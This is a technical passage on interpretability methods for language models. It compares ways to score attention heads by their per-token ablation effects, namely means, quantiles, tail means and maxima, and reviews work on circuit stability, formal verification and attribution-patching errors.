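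In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicts "file" even though it doesn't occur in the clean prompt. The researchers again suggest that components outside the circuit play a strong role on certain inputs, but they could not find and statistically confirm a general pattern in these failures. Because the failures follow the corrupted prompt, spoofing is a likely explanation. Spoofing may also explain the failures in the gift task, where the circuit's top prediction is "them" in eight of the ten worst mixed pairs. "Them" would fit the corrupted prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone.

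Comparing results across the million combinations of clean and corrupted prompts could separate the two explanations. If the circuit does badly on a clean prompt with almost every corrupted prompt, that clean prompt probably depends on something outside the circuit. A corrupted prompt that worsens results for almost every clean prompt is probably misleading the model. In the first case, restoring the missing connections one head at a time would show which head the circuit lacks.

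The greater-than circuit has a simpler worst case. It diverges most from the model when the clean year ends in a high number such as 94, which leaves only five valid answers, and the corrupted year ends in 01, which leaves 98. Even in the ten worst pairs, its top answer matches the model's.

That agreement casts doubt on the size of the divergences for mixed pairs, because some of them don't fit the outputs listed beside them. One gift pair has a divergence of 13.50 nats, yet the circuit's first choice is "Allison", the correct answer. The first choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so it can contribute at most 10.8 nats, and the listed logits imply far less. The model gives little probability to any other token. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The outputs listed for matched gift pairs are consistent with their divergences, so the matched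 figures are safer to rely on.

### How many samples a percentile needs

A high percentile in a sample may be lower than the true one, because the sample can miss rare failures. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore derive a sample size that gives an upper bound with a chosen confidence. Let *x_p* be the true percentile, with *p* written as a fraction. Draw *n* independent samples, sort them from low to high, and use the value at position ⌈(*p* + ε)*n*⌉ as the bound x̂*_p*, where ε is a safety margin. This bound is too low only if at least that many samples fall below *x_p*. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so

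$$\Pr(\hat x_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil - 1;\; n,\; p\big)$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function. The result holds for a distribution of any shape.

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin (percentage points) | Independent samples needed | Value that serves as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 4 | 59 | largest |
| 95th | 95% | 1 | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
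| 99th | 95% | 0.5 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99th | 99% | 0.5 | 1,736 | 9th largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.05 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

A wide margin requires fewer samples but can make the bound much too high. For example, with a margin of four points, the bound on the 95th percentile is an estimate of roughly the 99th.

The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because each clean prompt appears in a thousand of them. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider cautious. This gives 93% confidence in the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.5 points. More extreme percentiles are much less certain, because only about one sample in 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile.

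The same formula applies to the per-token effects of a single head, although tokens from one document aren't independent either. No sample size bounds the maximum, because results on inputs above the chosen percentile can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the samples, so testing a million prompts built from eight objects guarantees nothing about prompts that include a ninth.

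### Circuits that change with the dataset

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) later tested whether circuit discovery is reliable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, they measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small separately for every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Head B in the constructed example varies far more, with a standard deviation 14 times its mean. Prompts from one template are much more alike than tokens in ordinary text, so they may not show unevenness like head B's. A standard deviation also can't rule out a few extreme prompts.

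With a common gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues then repeated circuit discovery on resampled data in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Sampling alone should cause some change, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this noise before judging whether a circuit found on one version of a task fails on another.

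Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, went further and guaranteed that a circuit stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces a few examples. Their method deletes each example at random with probability *q*, finds a circuit on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the component appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of runs. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions that meet this threshold hold for any

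$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln q} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset. With *q* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which they used for image models, *r* is 1. In GPT-2 Small, their circuits kept 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections on the gift task and 75% fewer on greater-than.

Requiring this kind of stability can exclude heads that matter rarely. If a head enters the circuit only when one example is in the data, then with *q* = 0.6 that example remains in 40% of the runs, and the method excludes the head. Anani and colleagues regard unstable components as mostly spurious, and they show some that are in their image models, such as neurons that respond to wrists in a circuit for digital watches. But the method would also exclude a head that determines the answer on one unusual prompt. Listing the unstable components and testing them on the examples that bring them into the circuit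 would distinguish spurious components from those that matter rarely.

### Proofs that cover a range of inputs

Sampling leaves gaps between the tested inputs, and mathematical proof can close some of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit to stay close to the model throughout a small neighbourhood *Z* of the chosen inputs:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

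Here *f_C* and *f_G* are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and δ is the tolerance. To check the condition, the method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and a program then computes guaranteed limits on the difference between the two outputs. The method removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the condition still holds.

On four image datasets, all the circuits they found this way met the condition, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by testing sampled inputs. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. The networks were small image classifiers, so the percentages are weak evidence about attention heads. The proofs also cover only small changes to the chosen images, so they leave out any unusual kind of image that no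 one included.

Hadad and colleagues also give a toy example in which testing components one at a time misleads. A circuit combines the outputs of three components, *x₂*, *x₁* and *x₁*, by exclusive or. The two copies of *x₁* cancel, so the result is *x₂*. Removing any one component gives the wrong answer, but removing both copies of *x₁* leaves the result unchanged. Similarly, two heads that cancel each other could both look essential in single ablations when the model needs neither. This is the opposite of a head and its backup, which can each look unnecessary when the model needs one of them.

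Proofs about language models are still limited in scope. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check claims about small circuits over a stated set of inputs, including whether each connection is necessary. It does not attempt to verify whole language models. *BlockCert* (2025) combines proofs with error measurements on test prompts for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

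The work closest to single heads is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026). They try to prove that the token a head attends to most stays the same under any small change to the input vectors. Earlier research gave heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 Small the same label because both attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. On 60 gift prompts with a very small perturbation, the proof succeeded every time for head 0.10 but only once for head 0.1.

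Zhang and colleagues say that inspecting single inputs can't reveal this difference, but there are signs of it in the unperturbed prompts, where head 0.10 attends as expected on all 60 and head 0.1 on only 36. The computed limits are cautious, so the attention may stay the same even when a proof fails. The guarantee also covers only attention, not the loss, so it doesn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on either head.

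## Maxima, quantiles and other alternatives to the mean

The mean importance score reduces a head's per-token effects to one number. Other single-number scores can be computed from the same ablation run but give more weight to rare large effects. The choice depends on what the ranking is for and whether the sample contains enough affected tokens to measure.

### Six scores from one ablation run

Let *d_h(t)* be the per-token effect of head *h* as before, and let $d_{(1)} \ge d_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge d_{(N)}$ be the same *N* values sorted from largest to smallest. Besides the plain mean, we can compute:

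- the maximum, $\max_t d_h(t) = d_{(1)}$;
- the quantile at level *p*, which is the smallest value *q* such that at least a fraction *p* of tokens have $d_h(t) \le q$ (the 99th percentile has *p* = 0.99);
- the tail mean over the top fraction α, $\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} d_{(i)}$;
- the root mean square, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t d_h(t)^2}$;
- the share of tokens above a threshold *c*, which is the number of tokens with $d_h(t) > c$ divided by *N*;
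- the mean over a chosen subset *S* of tokens, $\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} d_h(t)$.

The three constructed heads show how much the choice of statistic matters. Head A saves 0.01 nats on every token, head B saves 2 nats on 0.5% of tokens, and head C saves 4 nats on 0.2% of tokens.

| Score | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
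| 99.9th percentile | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| Tail mean, top 1% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tail mean, top 0.1% | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| Root mean square | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of tokens above 0.5 nats | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Mean over a 1% subset with all of C's tokens and none of B's | 0.01 | 0 | 0.8 |

A quantile can miss the tail completely. The 99th percentile ranks A first and gives B and C zero, because each leaves more than 99% of tokens unaffected. The 99.9th percentile reverses the order. A quantile therefore works only if we know roughly how rare the affected tokens are.

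The tail mean doesn't have this blind spot, but its ranking also depends on the cutoff. Over the top 1%, B and C each score exactly 100 times their mean, because all the tokens they affect fall within that 1%. This puts both far above A but keeps B ahead of C, as the mean does. C overtakes B only when the cutoff is below 0.4%.

The root mean square needs no cutoff. Its square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so for a given mean it is higher when a head's effects are more uneven across tokens. One token with an effect of 4 nats adds as much to the sum of squares as 160,000 tokens with an effect of 0.01. Pruning scores that average squared gradients use the same idea.

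These scores also differ when a head harms some predictions. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 4 nats on 0.2% of tokens and raises it by 4 nats on another 0.2%. Its mean is zero, its maximum and top-1% tail mean are the same as C's, and its root mean square is 0.25, higher than C's. Removing this head would leave the average loss unchanged but make predictions much worse on some tokens and much better on others.

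### The strongest attention link in each example

A maximum already appears in one published score for heads, though only inside an average. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scored the heads of BERT by their most influential link between two tokens. If *A_ij* is a head's attention from token *i* to token *j* and *F* is the probability of the correct answer, the attribution of that link is

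$$\text{Attr}_{ij} = A_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient while α scales all the attention weights in the layer from zero to their actual values. This makes it less dependent on the slope at a single point than an ordinary gradient. The head's score is then

$$I_h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_{i,j}\, \text{Attr}_{ij}^{(m)}$$

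where *m* runs over *M* = 200 held-out examples. A head that relies on one pair of words in every example scores well, however many other pairs the example contains. A head that matters in only one example does not. If its strongest link has an attribution of 0.5 there and zero in the other 199 examples, its score is 0.0025, below that of a head with an attribution of 0.01 in every example.

Hao and colleagues removed heads in order of this score on four classification tasks and compared the results with the gradient score of Michel, Levy and Neubig. They describe the two scores as competitive overall. The largest reported gap was on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. With only 10% of heads left, their ranking gave an accuracy of about 60%, compared with about 40% for the older score. The new score both takes a maximum and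 averages the gradient along a path, while the old one does neither, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Averaging the path-based attributions over all links, instead of taking the largest, would separate the effects of the two changes.

The ranking also depended on the task. The important heads were largely the same on three tasks that compare two sentences, but different heads mattered for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Taking the maximum within each example can't identify heads that matter only for a kind of task missing from the dataset.

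### One ranking for all examples or one for each

Ranking the heads separately on each example, instead of averaging across examples first, would reveal heads that matter only in a few of them. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, compared the two approaches on a medical task. Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model writes a code one token at a time, and its first letter indicates a broad clinical area. For each such choice, Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the token it wrote:

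$$m = z_y - \ln \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}$$

where *z_y* is the logit of the chosen token and the sum covers its competitors. A head's importance is the fall in *m* when mean ablation removes its output at that position.

Many heads had an effect even where the model was deciding nothing. At positions in the model's written reasoning, with a random letter as the supposed choice, the procedure still declared 309 heads helpful and 282 harmful. Saha Roy therefore subtracted this background from each head's average effect on real choices. In the notation above, the score is a difference between two subset means:

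$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} d_h(t) - \frac{1}{|S_0|}\sum_{t \in S_0} d_h(t)$$

with *S* for the choices and *S₀* for the other positions, and with *d* now measuring the fall in *m*. The subtraction would reduce head A's score to zero, since it has the same effect everywhere.

A single ranking for all summaries worked well. Removing its top eight heads eliminated 62% of the preference for the first letter in the median summary, while removing eight random heads eliminated almost none. Removing the top eight had a larger effect than removing random heads on 95 of 100 summaries. Saha Roy also copied the heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's summary, where the model had made a different choice. Copying the outputs of the top 40 heads restored 86% of the original choice.

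The summary's own ranking sometimes worked better than the common ranking. With 40 heads, the common ranking came within 0.04 of it on the copying test, where 1 means complete recovery. This is good evidence that the common heads account for most of the copying in a typical summary. But the recovery figures are medians over summaries, so a few summaries that depend on unusual heads could go unnoticed.

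Saha Roy kept the common ranking because each summary had too few choices to reliably identify the heads specific to it. The 100 reasoning texts contained 2,064 choices of a first letter, or about 21 per text, to rank 1,600 heads. Keeping every head that appears in any summary's top 40 would be even less reliable, because if the rankings were pure noise, 92% of all heads would appear in at least one of 100 lists. Heads that rank high in two separate halves of the same summary's choices would be better candidates.

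### Measuring a head without removing it

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, relate heads to single tokens by a different route. They make many small random changes to a head's weights, favouring changes that keep the average loss low, and record which tokens become easier or harder to predict. In simplified notation, the susceptibility of head *h* to token *t* is

$$\chi_h(t) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_t(w) - L(w)\big)$$

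Here *w\** stands for the trained weights, *w* for the changed ones, *L* for the average loss and *ℓ_t* for the loss on token *t*. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the values. A negative value then means that changes that damage the model overall also make this token harder to predict, so the head helps predict it. A positive value means that the head makes the token harder to predict.

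The method was tested on the 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. The values differed between uses of the same token. In scientific papers, one head's values for the token "to" were positive where "to" was an ordinary word and negative where it was part of a typesetting command. An average over every "to" would combine the positive and negative values.

Susceptibilities cannot substitute for per-token ablation effects, because changing a head's weights slightly is a very different intervention from removing the head. Baker and colleagues compared the two measures for two heads, on computer code and on mathematics problems, and found negligible correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities add information. It also means that the tokens with extreme susceptibilities are not, in general, the tokens where removing the head raises the loss most.

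Most of the variation was also common to all heads. One pattern, related to where words begin and end, explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The pattern that separated the induction heads and their helpers from the rest explained only 1.8% and 0.4%. This smaller pattern is probably real, because it appeared in all four models that the researchers trained from different random starts. But a ranking of tokens by raw susceptibility would mostly reflect what the heads have in common. The cost is also considerable. Baker and colleagues report about $5,000 for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at one stage of training.

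### An uncertainty bonus for weights

A component that matters rarely will look important in some batches of data and useless in others. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *PLATON*, use such fluctuations to decide what to prune. For each weight θ, their method computes the sensitivity *I* = |θ · ∂𝓛/∂θ| on every batch, keeps a running average *Ī*, and keeps another running average *Ū* of how far *I* departs from *Ī*. The score is

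$$S = \bar I \cdot \bar U$$

A weight with low average sensitivity can survive pruning if its sensitivity varies a lot. That variation may come from the weights changing during training rather than from rare examples.

Multiplying average sensitivity by variation helped somewhat. With 90% of BERT's weights removed, accuracy on film-review sentiment was 90.5% for the product, 89.4% for average sensitivity alone and 89.3% for variation alone. Dividing by variation instead, which favours steady weights, lowered accuracy to 80.9%. On a small entailment task, the accuracies were 65.3%, 63.6%, 64.3% and 56.7%, in the same order.

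These results concern individual weights. The only test on groups removed structured sets of weights, such as whole columns of a matrix, and didn't include a ranking of heads. If we applied the same product to heads, head A would score zero because its effect never varies, and we would prune it first even though it reduces the loss as much as B does. Adding the uncertainty to the mean avoids this. With 10,000 independent tokens, the mean plus two standard errors is 0.010 for A, 0.013 for B and 0.012 for C. C is then no longer the first candidate for removal, which is reasonable because we can't establish from this sample that it matters less than A.

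### Samples that miss the tail or exaggerate it

No score can make up for affected tokens that are missing from the sample. If a head acts on a fraction *f* of tokens, the probability that *N* independent tokens include none of them is

$$(1 - f)^N$$

This gives the 13% chance mentioned earlier that a sample of 1,000 tokens includes none that head C affects. In that case, every score in the table except the chosen-subset mean would be zero. A sample needs about 1,500 independent tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected token, and about 7,900 to have a 95% chance of including at least ten.

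Another problem with the maximum is that it tends to grow with sample size, even if the head does nothing. Suppose a head has no real effect, but the random replacement vectors in resample ablation change the loss by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The expected maximum is about 0.16 nats over 1,000 tokens and 0.24 over a million. If the changes instead have a Pareto tail with exponent 1.5, a sample a thousand times as large has a typical maximum a hundred times as large. We can therefore compare maxima only between heads measured on the same tokens.

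The tail mean stabilizes as the sample grows, but noise still inflates it. The useless head above has a mean effect of zero but a top-1% tail mean of 0.13 nats, because we selected the tokens with the largest errors. A second resampling removes most of this bias. We choose the top tokens with one set of random replacements, then average the effects at those tokens with another, independent set. Noise that raised a value in the first set is not expected to raise it in the second, so the useless head's expected score falls to zero, while a real effect remains.

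For a head as sparse as C, the tail mean over the top 1% of tokens is 100 times the overall mean, so both have the same relative standard error, about 22% with 10,000 tokens. The extra difficulty of estimating the tail mean comes from selecting the tokens rather than from averaging over fewer of them.

### Large effects that gradients miss

Gradients can badly underestimate a large effect, as in the earlier example with two candidate tokens. Attribution patching, a common shortcut that relies on them, estimates what would happen if a component's activation *a* changed to its value *a′* on another input:

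$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal{L}$$

Attribution patching extrapolates in a straight line from the current activation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for components that the method wrongly rates as unimportant in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes of these errors.

Gradient-based estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and scores the first 8 higher than the second, which gives the first an attention weight of 0.9997. The curve that turns scores into weights is almost flat there. If another input would lower the first score by 10, a linear estimate from the gradient gives a fall in the weight of 0.003, but the actual fall is 0.88, more than 250 times as large. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and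 use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the heads takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

The other cause is cancellation. A component's direct effect and its effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly the same size, so a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. To reduce this risk, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. The correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. A maximum or a tail mean depends on single prompts and tokens, so it is more exposed to this error than the mean.

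Even a perfect estimate of importance would have missed some components that mattered on a single prompt, because Kramár and colleagues define true importance as an average over prompts. An effect of 1 nat on one of their 120 pairs of prompts, with no effect on the others, averages 0.008 nats. They observed components in the gift task that responded only to a particular name, and they note that whether such a component should count depends on the researcher's goal. Their method for bounding the size of missed effects, which replaces random groups of the remaining components, also concerns the average, so it can't rule out a large effect on a single prompt.

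A newer test puts a number on such an error for one head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report that head L4H11 of GPT-2 Small ranks 7th on the gift task by exact replacement but 27th by the gradient estimate, which is 4.4 times too low. They trace most errors of this kind to the curved response of later parts of the network. Their remedy adds the next term of the expansion:

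$$\hat\Delta_2 = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta, \qquad \tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here δ is the change *a′* − *a*, and *H* contains the second derivatives. The ratio *R̃* compares the added term with the original estimate, so a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For L4H11 it was 1.32, and the correction raised the head to 12th place.

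The warning is more dependable than the correction when attention is saturated. In the two-position example, the ratio of 5 is a clear warning, but the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.020, still far from 0.88. On the gift task in Pythia-410M, a single correction step raised the error for the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects, while five smaller steps reduced it to 18%. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in that model, a threshold of 0.3 for the ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Zhang and Wang suggest using the ratio to decide which components deserve more computation.

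Gradients often save little compute for tail scores, because one backward pass through the average loss gives each head's average effect but not its effect on each token. Estimating the effects separately for each token in a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 backward passes, while ablating each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in turn takes 144 forward passes and gives the exact loss on every token.

### Held-out data and matched controls

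The head with the highest score in one sample will usually score lower in the next, because part of its lead was luck. This problem is worse for maxima and tail means, which depend on a few tokens, than for averages. Huang guarded against it in GPT-2 Small by choosing the five heads with the largest mean effects on 100 copying problems and measuring them on another 100. On the new problems, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 nats on average.

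Huang compared that with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats. Four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where removing any head tends to be disruptive, so Huang also tried 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. These averaged 0.051 nats. No set of either kind reached 0.412. The controls required no extra runs because the effects of all 144 heads were already known.

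A third check tested whether the heads mattered specifically for copying. Ablating them harmed copying more than arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with 500 problems, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded it rose to 27%. It is well established that the heads matter for copying, but not that they matter for copying in particular.

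The same design would work for a tail score, with two changes. The split should keep each document whole, so that near-identical tokens don't appear on both sides. We should also compute the tail score for the control heads, because every head has some tokens it affects most, and a top-1% tail mean of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret until we know what ordinary heads in the same layer score.

### When the mean is the right score

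The mean is the only score here that tells us the total cost of removing a head:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_h(t) = N\,\bar d_h$$

If every token counts equally and we care about the probability the model gives to the whole text, only the mean of the distribution matters. By that standard, C is a better head to remove than A. Choosing by the maximum or tail mean would remove A instead and leave the model with a higher total loss.

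Means are also easier to combine than percentiles. The mean over a mixture of 90% prose and 10% code is 0.9 times the mean for prose plus 0.1 times the mean for code, but a percentile of the mixture can't be computed from the same percentile of each part. If some tokens matter more than others, a weighted total, $\sum_t w_t\, d_h(t)$, often expresses this better than a tail score. Under such a total, head C overtakes head A once its tokens count more than 1.25 times as much as the rest.

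The mean even limits how common severe damage can be. If a head never harms a prediction, the share of tokens that lose at least *c* nats without it is at most

$$\frac{\bar d_h}{c}$$

A head with a mean effect of 0.008 nats can therefore have an effect of 4 nats on at most 0.2% of tokens, and C reaches this limit. A low mean rules out frequent large effects but not rare ones. For heads that also do harm, the bound holds if we count negative effects as zero before averaging.

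### Compression, explanation and guarantees

For compression, the mean is a sensible first ranking, since we usually want to save memory or computation with the smallest total increase in loss. We can then use the tail mean and the means over important subsets to veto removals. With limits of 0.009 nats on the mean and 0.5 nats on the top 1%, for example, we would keep all three constructed heads: A because of its mean, C because of its tail and B because of both. Subset means are the better veto when we know which abilities we must preserve, as when Xiao and colleagues scored heads only on passkeys. A rule that rewards consistency across tasks, like the factor Tan and colleagues used, works against specialised heads. We can't add any of these scores across heads, because one head may be the backup for another, so we still have to remove the selected heads together and measure the loss again.

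Explaining a head requires more than one number. The share of tokens above a threshold measures how often the head matters, and the tail mean measures how much it matters on those tokens. A researcher can read the most affected passages to form a hypothesis, but should also test it on a random sample of the other passages, because the top ones may show only one of the head's functions. The maximum is a poor basis for ranking heads, but it helps find a passage worth reading.

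A guarantee needs a bound that holds beyond the sample. The sample-size formula from the circuit tests gives such a bound for a percentile, but bounding the maximum requires a mathematical proof. A sample can bound the tail mean only if we know a limit on the size of a single effect, because otherwise one unseen token could raise the tail mean by any amount.
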